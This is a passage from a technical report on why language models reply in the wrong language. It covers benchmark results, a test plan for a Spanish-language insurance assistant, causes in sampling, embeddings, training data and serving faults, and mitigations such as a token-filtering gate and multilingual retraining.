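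Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, ran a broader test with four examples per prompt. They measured the average LPR of six models, each with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, on the benchmark for every pairing of example language and reply language. Examples in Latin-script languages caused more confusion than examples in other scripts, and replies in non-Latin scripts were more affected. How closely the two languages were related didn't predict how much confusion occurred, as every correlation was below 0.3.

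They also report a correlation of 0.63 between how much confusion a language causes when used in examples and how much confusion occurs in replies that should be in that language. This appears to conflict with the finding about scripts, in which the languages with more confused replies caused less confusion as examples, so neither result is a sound basis for choosing example languages. The patterns also differed between models, apart from some similarity within a family such as Llama 3.2, so operators need to test their own model with the examples they plan to use.

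### Broken instructions and unwritten policies

If a user writes in Spanish for ten messages and then in English, a Spanish reply isn't obviously a mistake. The user may want to change language, or may have pasted in an English question without thinking about the language. Kim and colleagues treat the models' different behaviour as a matter of design. Each model in effect had an unwritten language policy.

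The researchers then added a system prompt: "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message." The share of replies that switched to English when the user did went from 7.7% to 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.8% to 0.7% for Command R+. Replying in Spanish had been a debatable choice before the instruction, but now it broke a stated rule, and each model did so in more than nine replies out of ten.

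An assessor needs to distinguish these two cases because they call for different remedies. If the operator never specified which language to use, the first step is to write down a policy and test again. If the model doesn't follow an existing policy, the operator needs another control, such as a check on each reply before the user sees it.

How the operator phrases the policy also matters. The models that Oh and colleagues tested did almost perfectly when the prompt named a language but unevenly when it gave a rule for working one out. An operator with a single output language can name it, but one who promises to answer in each user's own language has to rely on the model to work out which language to use, and these models often got that wrong. All the complex benchmark prompts that GPT-4o failed had named the language, so naming it is no guarantee either.

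Any reply in an undeclared language breaks a scope claim, even if the user wanted that language. Suppose a service declares only Spanish but doesn't tell the model so. Going by the scores in the table, after a switch from Spanish to English, 94.5% of GPT-5's replies would break the claim, while Claude Opus 4.5, which scores much lower, would mostly keep to Spanish. A tester should therefore record both whether each reply broke a stated instruction and whether it was in a declared language.

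### A test matrix for a Spanish-language service

Suppose a US health insurer runs an assistant for its Spanish-speaking members. The system prompt tells the model to reply only in Spanish, and Spanish is the only declared output language. The insurer's policy documents are in English. For each question, software finds relevant passages in these documents and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant can also look up the status of a claim.

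Retrieval puts English text into nearly every prompt, so its effect needs separate tests. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses translations of the questions, instructions, examples and retrieved passages in three question-answering datasets to change the language of one part while keeping the rest fixed. The insurer can do the same. It should also include irrelevant passages, since a search sometimes returns them and *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) treats even one unrelated foreign sentence as a source of errors.

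The lookups also create a risk that the model will switch languages. Annotators for *BabelArena* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), examined 2,000 logs already flagged for inconsistent language. English accounted for 91.2% of the switches. In one group of tests, the agents commonly wrote a line such as "Let me check the weather now" in English before using a tool. Users can see those lines, so the insurer has to count them as output.

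The first row of the matrix below is the baseline, and each later row changes one thing about it. Every row requires a reply in Spanish.

| Condition | What the test changes | Reason to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: a short question in Spanish, with no documents | Gives a rate to compare the others with |
| English passages | Adds relevant English passages | The normal case for this service |
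| Irrelevant passage | Adds an unrelated passage in English | Searches return poor matches |
| Complex request | Asks for several tasks in one long Spanish message | GPT-4o's LPR fell to 82.1% in the tests by Marchisio and colleagues |
| English examples | Adds sample exchanges in English | One foreign example cut Command R's monolingual LPR by 30 points |
| Mixed message | Puts Spanish words in an English question, and English words in a Spanish one | Models misjudged the language in the tests by Oh and colleagues |
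| Change of language | Has the user switch to English after several Spanish turns | GPT-5 followed such switches in the tests by Kim and colleagues |
| Request for English | Has the user ask for an English reply | The user's instruction conflicts with the operator's |
| Exact wording | Has the user ask what a clause says word for word | The model may copy the English text |
| Claim lookup | Requires a tool, with results in English | English lines before tool calls, as in *BabelArena* |

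The insurer has to make a decision about some rows before anyone can score them. If a member asks for the exact wording of a clause, the insurer might want the English text beside a Spanish translation. That would be sensible, but the insurer would then have to declare English as an output language and test it. Otherwise the model should give only the translation. The names of drugs, plans and forms can stay in English if the insurer lists them as exceptions.

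The insurer could take 300 real questions from its members and adapt each one to every row, using the live service's sampling settings and reply lengths. If all 300 replies in a row pass, the error rate for that kind of input is probably below 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Because every row starts from the same questions, a higher error rate in one row suggests that row's change caused it. A script check can't tell Spanish from English, so the insurer would need fastText for the longer lines and a bilingual reader for a sample of the rest, especially the short lines before lookups.

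Conditions can also occur together, for example when a member sends a complex request that needs both English passages and a lookup. Testing every combination of the nine changes would take up to 2⁹, or 512, rows and more than 150,000 replies. It is more practical to find the combinations that occur often in the service's logs and add those.

An overall rate should weight each row by its share of the traffic. Suppose 90% of messages resemble the baseline, with a 1% error rate, and 10% come after a switch to English, with a 20% error rate. The overall rate is then 2.9%, and the messages after a switch produce more than two thirds of the errors. The insurer should also publish the separate rows, because the weighted figure only describes ordinary users. Someone who wants a reply in an untested language can choose the condition with the highest error rate and use it every time.

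## Tracing why a model switches language

The insurer's test matrix would show which conditions produce wrong-language replies, but not why. The cause may lie in the model's computation, its training data, or the software that runs it and returns its text to users. Each can change without the others. After testing ends, a developer can retrain the model, or an operator can raise the temperature or move to different hardware, and any of these changes can alter the wrong-language rate.

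### What the probabilities look like at a confusion point

A reply leaves the expected language at a confusion point, where the model samples a token from another language. To find out what was different about these points, Marchisio and colleagues had Command R write 100 tokens in answer to each of 15 Chinese prompts, at a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus threshold of 0.75. Unwanted English entered five of the 15 replies, at nine confusion points among the 1,500 sampled tokens.

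For every draw the researchers recorded how many tokens were in the nucleus and the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher when more tokens are about equally likely. (Language Confusion Entropy describes the languages in a finished reply, not the candidates for the next token.)

At the nine confusion points, the mean entropy was 1.228 and the nucleus held 3.56 tokens on average. At all other positions, the figures were 0.356 and 1.61. Away from their confusion points, the replies that switched were no more uncertain than the ten that stayed in Chinese, with a mean entropy of 0.337 compared with 0.365. In the reply that the researchers print in detail, the English word "called" was the third most likely token but had a 22.1% chance of being selected.

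Nine confusion points in five replies from one model are a very small sample. Part of the gap also follows from how sampling works. If the nucleus holds only one token and it is Chinese, the software cannot draw an English one, so most switches have to happen where the nucleus is larger. High entropy is also normal wherever several words would work equally well. Only nine of the 1,500 draws, or 0.6%, led to a switch, so flagging every uncertain step would mostly produce false alarms.

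### A worked example of temperature

Temperature changes how flat the probabilities are. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the software divides every score by the temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. A low *T* widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring tokens get most of the probability, and a high *T* narrows them. The toy example of continuing "the quick brown" used a temperature of 1. The table compares that setting with a temperature of 0.5, keeping the nucleus threshold at 0.75.

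| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Chance of selection at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Chance of selection at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 0.559 | 66.0% | 0.365 | 41.8% |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.186 | 22.0% | 0.210 | 24.1% |
| cube | −0.10 | 0.102 | 12.1% | 0.156 | 17.9% |
| 狐狸 (fox) | −0.20 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.141 | 16.2% |
| after | −0.30 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.128 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.5, "fox" and "dog" add up to 0.745, just short of the threshold. Adding "cube" brings the total to 0.847, which completes the nucleus and leaves the Chinese word out. At a temperature of 1 the Chinese word gets in, and at a temperature of 2 its chance of selection rises from 16.2% to 20.5%. (Readers who look up the example will find a caption that has the Chinese word becoming less likely as the temperature rises. The numbers in the example go the other way.)

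*Language Confusion Gate* has evidence that unlucky draws are only part of the explanation for language confusion. The Qwen team had Qwen3-8B translate sentences from FLORES-NO-LATIN and checked how it ranked the candidate tokens at the points where confusion occurred. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, so always taking the top-ranked token would not have prevented those errors. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of confusion points, but both percentages fit a sample of 141, with 80 and 140 cases.

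So a token in the right language was nearly always available, but more than half the time a token from another language scored higher. These findings don't explain why.

### Why some languages' tokens score higher

The Qwen team's partial answer concerns the last step of the model's computation. By then the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, its output embedding *e*ᵢ, which is fixed once training ends. The token's score is the product of the two:

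logitᵢ = *h* · *e*ᵢ = ‖*h*‖ × ‖*e*ᵢ‖ × cos(*h*, *e*ᵢ)

The bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical. The length of *h* is the same for every token at a given step, so the ranking depends only on the direction and length of each token's embedding. If two embeddings have the same positive cosine with *h*, the longer one gives its token a higher score.

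In an invented example, the hidden state has length 10 and the reply should be in Hebrew. A Hebrew token has an embedding of length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50, so it scores 5.0. A Chinese token is a slightly worse match, with a cosine of 0.45, but its embedding has length 1.2, so it scores 5.4. At a temperature of 1, the Chinese token is about one and a half times as likely as the Hebrew one. Dividing each score by the length of the token's embedding gives 5.0 for the Hebrew token and 4.5 for the Chinese one, so the Hebrew token ranks first.

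To see whether real models have such an imbalance, the Qwen team took the longest 5% of all output embeddings in five models and calculated what share of each language group's tokens were among them. If language made no difference, every figure in the table would be about 5%.

| Model | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.61 | 10.74 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.50 | 6.52 | 0.07 |
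| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95 | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| GPT-OSS | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers call the last group low-resource languages, meaning languages with little training text, but it includes every token in a script other than Chinese, Japanese or Latin, including Russian, Arabic and Korean. The group's share is well below 5% in all five models, which fits the common pattern of stray Chinese or English in Arabic, Hebrew or Korean text. At one confusion point the researchers plot for Qwen3-8B, dividing the scores by the embedding lengths removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten.

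The Qwen team says that this accounts for only some errors. Embedding length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have long embeddings, or between two languages with short embeddings. The imbalance also doesn't predict which models make the most errors. Llama 3.1 8B has a smaller share of long Chinese and Japanese embeddings than Qwen3-30B, yet it put Chinese or Japanese characters into three times as many translations. GPT-OSS has no Chinese or Japanese tokens among its longest 5% of embeddings, but 0.38% of its replies to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew contained such characters. A test of only the top 5% may miss smaller differences further down, so these cases don't refute the account. However, the table isn't enough to estimate a model's wrong-language rate.

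### Where in the network the switch happens

A model computes its hidden state in a series of layers, each adding to the result of the one before. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) looks for the layers where a model switches to the wrong language. It studies the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct, which often answers in English when it shouldn't.

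They first tested how much a single token matters. Whenever Llama 3 switched language, they replaced the token at the confusion point with the one that another version of the model produced for the same prompt. That version had further training on conversations in many languages and rarely makes the error. Averaged over the benchmark's 15 languages, the line-level pass rate (LPR) rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so the replacement repaired about half of the faulty replies. The rest still failed, probably because the model switched again further on. Italian rose from 34% to 86%, but Korean only from 23% to 45%.

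The researchers used TunedLens, which converts the hidden state at any layer into token probabilities, as if the computation ended there. For prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, they counted the English and target-language tokens among the ten most likely at each layer. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the reply went wrong. In correct replies, target-language tokens overtook them in the last few layers, but just before a confusion point, English tokens stayed ahead through the final layer.

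English had to be strong in the final layer of the confused replies, because the researchers put a reply in that group when the model output an English token. The more informative finding is that English also dominated the middle layers of replies in the correct language, so English there is not a warning sign in this model. The counts are rough because the researchers identified the language of individual tokens with fastText, which is unreliable on very short text.

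Nie and colleagues then went down to the level of neurons. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them in the part they studied, and each one adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. They scored a neuron by how much it raised the log probability of the wrong-language token:

importance = log *p*(token, with the neuron's contribution) − log *p*(token, without it)

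The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers, in line with the TunedLens result. Most of them mattered much less in the version with multilingual training. To test cause and effect, Nie and colleagues set 100 neurons to zero and measured the share of lines in the right language, averaged over 14 languages. Zeroing the neurons whose importance had fallen most after multilingual training raised that share from 35.7% to 77.8%. Zeroing the neurons that most often ranked as important left it almost unchanged, at 35.8%. A neuron can be active at many confusion points simply because the model needs it for most of what it writes.

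This is good evidence that a small part of the network affects whether Llama 3 8B switches language. But it covers only that one small model and prompts where the user expects a reply in the language of the question. Requests such as "Reply in Turkish" may fail in a different way.

### English-only instruction tuning

The neurons became less important because the second version of Llama 3 had different training data. Developers usually train a base model to continue text of all kinds, then give it instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good replies. Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on monolingual prompts. The table gives the average LPR, in percent, for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

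| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made both Llama models far worse at staying in the language of the prompt and both Command models better. The Llama base models mostly stayed in that language, which the tuned versions mostly failed to do. Base models aren't a real alternative for operators, though, because they often don't answer the question. Command R's base version, for instance, often translated a foreign-language prompt instead.

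Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Meta's tuning data was mainly English. To test this, they tuned Command R's base version on English examples only. Its LPR on all the monolingual prompts fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, then to 74.3% after preference tuning, also in English only. When 10% of the examples were in other languages, the LPR was 98.3%. This supports their explanation, but the drop from English-only tuning was far smaller than Llama's, so the Llama models may have had other problems.

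The same English-only data had the opposite effect on cross-lingual prompts, which are English instructions asking for another language, and raised the LPR from 1.1% to 78.3%. Marchisio and colleagues think following an English instruction matters more for this task than practice in the target language. A developer who tested only one kind of prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

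### An early Claude that answered English prompts in Russian

Llama's errors were switches into English, but early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Anthropic gave the fault its own section in the model's system card, the safety document it published with the release in February 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation in more detail.

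The researchers wanted to know what information the model was using before it switched. They worked with activations, which are hidden states from inside the network, and trained two more models to put them into words. Both began as copies of Claude. The first, called a verbalizer, receives the activation at one token and writes a short description of it. The second, called a reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to recompute the activation. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

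loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(verbalizer(*h*))‖²

A description can help the second model only if it carries some of the information in the activation, so the descriptions tend to become informative. After training, the pairs of models recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In the researchers' published example, the user wrote in English and the model answered in Russian. The transcript carries a warning about suicide and self-harm, so the user was probably in distress. The reply would have been no help unless the user could read Russian.

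The word "vodka" in the message doesn't seem to have caused the Russian reply. The descriptions had already referred to Russian at earlier tokens, and presented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They searched the descriptions for language names. In each conversation, the language of the reply came up persistently long before the reply began, while mentions of other languages stayed near zero.

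The language appeared early, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the prompt's original language. They later found training data that matched this description.

Such examples could cause the fault because each one rewards the model for answering an English prompt in another language, such as Russian, without any instruction to do so. The only clues to which language to reply in are traces of the original that survive translation, such as an odd turn of phrase or a typical topic. A model that learns to use those traces will also react to them in messages from native English speakers.

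The faulty examples would also have been easy to miss. The prompts were in English and the replies were in the language of the original prompt, so checking only the prompts or only the replies would have found nothing wrong. A check would have to compare the two languages within each example, then exclude genuine requests for translation.

The researchers predicted an unusual kind of data and then found it, which is fairly strong evidence. But their case study doesn't report how many faulty examples there were or describe a training run without them, which would have shown whether removing them stopped the switching. The model switched language in all five conversations, so they can't show how often the descriptions name a foreign language when the reply stays in English.

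The descriptions can also be false. In the researchers' tests, the verbalizer often invented details of the text, although it was more reliable about general themes and claims that recurred over several tokens. The references to Russian were of that more reliable kind, and the champagne test didn't depend on the verbalizer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes the training data as the cause without these qualifications.

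Other models show a similar pattern. Oh and colleagues found that a few Korean words in an English question were often enough to get a reply in Korean. The same kind of data may not be the cause, and outside testers usually can't check because they don't have access to the training data.

### Faults in the serving software

Claude has also produced wrong-language text for reasons unrelated to its training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that served Claude to users in August and September of that year. One fault put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A user might have seen สวัสดี, the Thai for "hello", in the middle of an English answer.

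The fault began on 25 August 2025, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that run on TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A feature meant to speed up computation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. The fault also caused obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Claude Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Claude was unaffected on other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic says that a small subset of users might have seen characters from the wrong language but gives no rate.

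Before a release, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check some replies by hand, and tries the change on a small group of users. None of this caught the fault in time. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a stray character had little effect on benchmark scores.
- The evaluations were noisy, which made a small drop in quality hard to distinguish from chance.
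- Two other faults overlapped with this one, each with different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.
- Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read when users had not reported them.

A benchmark that scores only the final answer does not penalise a Thai word in the middle of a correct explanation. Safety evaluations that check whether a model refused a dangerous request would miss the word too. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test should catch Thai in an English reply but would probably miss a Spanish or Indonesian word, although a fault that favours improbable tokens could also produce those.

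Another of the three faults shows how hard such problems can be to reproduce. It sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A tester who reran a suspicious prompt once and got a normal answer would have learned very little. Anthropic doesn't link this fault to wrong-language text.

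Serving also involves deliberate choices, such as the nucleus threshold. Anthropic typically uses 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude, while the Language Confusion Benchmark uses 0.75. In the fox example, a threshold of 0.99 would include all five tokens even at a temperature of 0.5, giving the Chinese word an 8.4% chance of selection instead of none. Real models usually give wrong-language tokens a far smaller probability, but a higher threshold includes more of them.

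To save memory and money, many operators also quantize a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R+ on the monolingual prompts in its original 16-bit form and in three quantized forms.

| Version of Command R+ | Average LPR | LPR in Indonesian | Average WPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99.3 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| 8-bit weights | 99.3 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
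| 8-bit weights and activations | 99.5 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 98.8 | 91.0 | 98.1 |

Compression to 8 bits did no harm, and 4-bit weights lowered the average LPR by only half a point. Most of that drop came from Indonesian, where LPR fell six points to 91%. Command R+ had scored between 95% and 99% in Indonesian over five ordinary runs, so the drop is probably not due to chance, though fastText may again have mistaken some Indonesian for Malay. The result is reassuring for this model, but it covers only one method of 4-bit compression and no cross-lingual prompts. An operator who declares Indonesian as an output language would need the Indonesian figure, because the average greatly understates the loss in that language.

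### Which evidence each cause invalidates

When a switch depends on the model's probabilities at a single step, a wrong-language rate holds only for the sampling settings at which the tester measured it. A test that finds no switching at a temperature of 0.3 is weak evidence about a service that runs at 1. Low-temperature services also need testing, because the wrong-language token can rank first. The rate for one language doesn't apply to another, since embedding lengths differ between scripts and replacing a single token helped Italian far more than Korean. Results from the same model with the same settings and similar prompts are still good evidence.

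Because training data can change which language a model answers in, test results from one version of a model are weak evidence about another. The Llama base models passed tests that their tuned versions failed badly, so an operator who tunes a model has to test it again, even if all the operator's examples are in English. The Claude case also weakens evidence from plain test prompts, because if small details of a message trigger the switch, a few hundred short, neutral questions may contain none of them. For a service whose users write in English as a second language, a better test set would include messages written by second-language speakers and messages translated into English.

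When a serving fault occurs, tests run before release no longer show what users receive. A tester who checked Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025, or through Amazon Bedrock in the last week of August, would not have seen the Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in Anthropic's own service. The results would have been correct for the software tested. Safety results have the same limit, because a fault that raises the probability of improbable tokens can change what a reply says as well as its language. Only checks on live replies can detect such changes, and they need to continue for as long as the service runs.

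The insurer with the Spanish-language assistant could record the model version, sampling settings and hosting platform with every test result, and run the matrix again when one of them changes. It controls the sampling settings, and suppliers usually announce new model versions. But a supplier may change its servers without notice, as happened to Claude's users on 25 August, and the insurer may first learn of the change when a member reports Thai text in her claim letter.

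## Reducing unrequested switching and what each method costs

The insurer can't repair its supplier's servers, but it can choose settings and prompts that make wrong-language text less likely. An organisation that runs its own model can also filter the candidate tokens during generation or retrain the model. Changing a setting is free, while the most expensive method requires a training run on eight high-end GPUs. Some methods also make the model's answers less accurate.

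### Sampling settings

A wrong-language token appears only if the sampler selects it, so the simplest remedy is to make sampling less random. Marchisio and colleagues varied Command R's temperature and nucleus threshold *p* one at a time, from a default of *T* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.75. The table gives the average word-level (WPR) and line-level (LPR) pass rates in percent.

| Setting | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
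|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 68.1 |
| T = 0.3 (default) | 96.3 | 94.0 | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| T = 0.7 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| T = 1 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 96.8 | 64.0 |
| p = 0.1 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 98.9 | 68.0 |

(The running text of the paper gives 83.5% for monolingual WPR at *T* = 1, but the six language scores in its table do average 86.5%.)

Most of the harm from raising the temperature occurs between 0.7 and 1, and its size varies by language. Over that range, monolingual WPR fell from 91.8% to 74.5% in Japanese and from 90.3% to 74.7% in Chinese, but only from 98.0% to 95.9% in Arabic. An operator who specifies Japanese has a good reason to stay below 1. Lowering the temperature below 0.7 brings little further benefit, and shrinking the nucleus helps about as little.

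Lowering the sampling temperature barely improves cross-lingual LPR. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the top-ranked token, yet Command R still failed about a third of the cross-lingual prompts. *Language Confusion Gate* reports a similarly small effect on stray characters. When Qwen3-8B always took the top token, the share of its translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. A low temperature also makes text less varied, which matters more to someone writing fiction than to an insurer.

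Beam search keeps several partial replies at once, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the extended versions with the highest total probability. A beam size of 1 is the same as always taking the top token. Raising the beam size from 1 to 10 increased Command R's monolingual WPR from 97.8% to 99.0% and its cross-lingual WPR from 94.9% to 96.7%, but cross-lingual LPR fell from 74.1% to 68.4%. The loss was largest in languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Korean and Vietnamese, where LPR fell from 73.9% to 65.6%. Marchisio and colleagues don't explain the drop. It may happen because a reply entirely in English sometimes has a higher total probability than one in the requested language, and a wider search is more likely to find it.

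Beam search also reportedly beats nucleus sampling on cross-lingual LPR, but the evidence is weak. Always taking the top token scored 68.1% in the temperature tests and 74.1% in the beam tests, although the procedure should be the same in both. That gap is as large as the effect of the beam itself. Beam search also multiplies the computation, because the model extends several replies instead of one.

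### Examples and explanations in the prompt

Sample exchanges can help a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions answer in the right language. To demonstrate the task, Marchisio and colleagues gave Command R's base version five questions with answers, none in the language being tested. Monolingual LPR rose from 86.2% to 99.0% and cross-lingual LPR from 1.1% to 95.0%.

Most operators use instruction-tuned models, where the effect is less predictable. In the earlier tests, a single foreign-language example sharply lowered Command R's monolingual score. But on complex cross-lingual prompts, one example helped at every length. It helped most on the longest third of prompts, raising LPR from 38.0% to 67.7%. An operator that handles only cross-lingual requests can add an example to all of them, but a service that also handles monolingual requests would need to add it only to the cross-lingual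 ones.

Explaining the problem to the model helped very little. The Qwen team wrote a prompt that defined language confusion, showed a Korean sentence containing the English word "yard", and gave the corrected sentence. Qwen3-8B's rate of stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 4.2%. Always taking the most likely token gave the same small gain. Naming the reply language in the prompt probably works better, since the models that Oh and colleagues tested did almost perfectly when it was named.

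### The Language Confusion Gate

When a model switches to the wrong language, its top candidates for the next token usually include one from the right language. *Language Confusion Gate*, a paper from the Qwen team, describes a filter that leaves the model unchanged and removes the wrong-language candidates just before the software draws a token, so the right-language ones remain.

The first step is to sort the vocabulary into four families. Qwen3's 151,936 tokens divide into 27,658 Chinese and Japanese tokens, 94,666 Latin-script tokens, 10,355 symbols (including digits and punctuation), and 19,257 tokens in a "low-resource" family that covers every other script. When a token holds only part of a character, the software infers its script from its bytes if it can and otherwise counts it as a symbol.

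The gate is a small neural network with two layers. It reads the model's final hidden state at each step and gives each family a probability *q* of being acceptable for the next token. Its training labels come from the model's own rankings, after a correction for the long embeddings that favour Chinese and English. The researchers divide each token's score by the length of its embedding, keep the top candidates, and label each family:

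*y*ᵢ = 1 if any remaining candidate belongs to family *i*, and 0 otherwise

Training then adjusts the gate to reduce the mismatch between its probabilities and these labels:

loss = − Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *q*ᵢ) ]

In the invented Hebrew example, this division moved the Hebrew token ahead of the Chinese one. If enough other Hebrew tokens also overtake it, the Chinese token drops out of the candidates, and the gate learns that Chinese is unacceptable at that point. This method needs no human labels. But wherever the model still ranks the wrong language highly after the correction, the gate learns to allow it.

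When the model writes a reply, the software applies the gate as follows:

1. It computes the scores for all tokens as usual and lists those that could be drawn under the current sampling settings.
2. It treats as allowed every family the gate accepts, plus symbols, the low-resource family, and the family of the last token that wasn't a symbol.
3. If no token on the list belongs to a disallowed family, it draws normally.
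4. If the model's strongest candidates include nothing from the families the gate accepts, it also draws normally, on the assumption that the gate is wrong. It checks two sets, one of up to 5 tokens and one of up to 20.
5. Otherwise it removes the disallowed tokens and draws from the rest.

The table shows the percentage of translations with stray characters on FLORES-NO-LATIN, with and without the gate.

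| Model | Chinese or Japanese, no gate | Chinese or Japanese, gate | Latin, no gate | Latin, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reported order-of-magnitude reduction holds for Qwen3-30B but not for Gemma, whose rates started low and only halved. A gate trained without the length correction cut Llama's rate of Latin letters only to 5.7%, compared with 2.9% with the correction. Translation quality, measured by similarity to the reference translations, stayed the same or rose slightly.

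On other tasks, the gate reduced performance only slightly. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the INCLUDE questions fell from 71.1% to 70.8% with the gate. On programming problems, where the models reasoned before answering, Qwen3-8B solved 67.2% on a single attempt with the gate and 67.9% without it. Given ten attempts per problem, it solved 84.4% with the gate and 86.7% without it.

The gate also removes some foreign words that belong in the text. In translations where human annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used English naturally, the gate would have allowed the English at 86.7% of those points. On sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with any Latin letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%. The references had them in 38.4% of cases, though Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such gate as far as the researchers knew, used them in only 23.3%. An insurer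 that needs drug names to appear in Latin letters in Arabic replies should test for this loss.

Training a gate takes little compute. The largest took about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs, using 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages. But a gate needs the model's hidden state at every step, so only someone who runs the model can install one.

### What the four families leave out

The gate cannot block an English sentence in a French reply, because French and English tokens are both in the Latin family. It would not help the Spanish-language insurer, whose main risk is switching into English. It also cannot block a Chinese word in a Japanese reply, because Chinese and Japanese share a family.

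The gate never blocks the low-resource family, which is a larger gap than its name suggests because the family contains Russian, Arabic, Korean, Hindi, Thai and Greek. The researchers left these languages unblocked because they think text in a high-resource language rarely slips into a low-resource one, but two cases described earlier show that it happens. Llama 3.1 8B put Ukrainian words into a Korean reply, and Anthropic's server fault put Thai into English replies. The gate also would not have stopped the early Claude Opus 4.6 from answering English prompts in Russian.

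The gate can stop many switches before they start, but it can't bring back a reply that has already switched, because it always allows the previous token's family. Once a Hebrew reply has gone into English, the gate has to keep allowing English tokens. Its results therefore support a scope claim about stray Chinese, Japanese and Latin characters in replies written in other scripts, and very little else.

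### Retraining on multilingual examples

Adding other languages to the training data directly changes which language the model prefers to answer in. When Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R, having 10% of the examples in other languages was enough to raise monolingual LPR to 98.3%. Much of the multilingual data was machine-translated, so a developer may not need thousands of new examples from native speakers.

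Only line-level results improved. Monolingual WPR fell from 98.7% for the base model to 95.5% after the multilingual tuning, and to 93.4% after a further round of preference tuning in which half the data was multilingual. The share of replies with no detected error of either kind (LPR × WPR) fell from 93.9% to about 86% in Japanese but rose from about 68% to 89% in Chinese. On cross-lingual prompts, the extra languages did not improve LPR at the first stage, where it was 78.2% with them and 78.3% without. After preference tuning, it was 89.4% with multilingual data and 85.7% with English alone.

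Retraining can also make a model worse at other tasks. Choo and colleagues measured the accuracy of their four small models on ten sets of tasks before and after each kind of tuning. The table shows that accuracy alongside the response pass rate (the share of replies without a wrong-language word) under both rules for counting English. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Pass rate, English neutral | Accuracy | Pass rate, English an error | Accuracy |
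|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68 | 58.35 | 63.27 | 58.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.14 | 50.71 | 47.20 | 50.71 |
| DPO | 98.31 | 55.94 | 72.73 | 54.60 |
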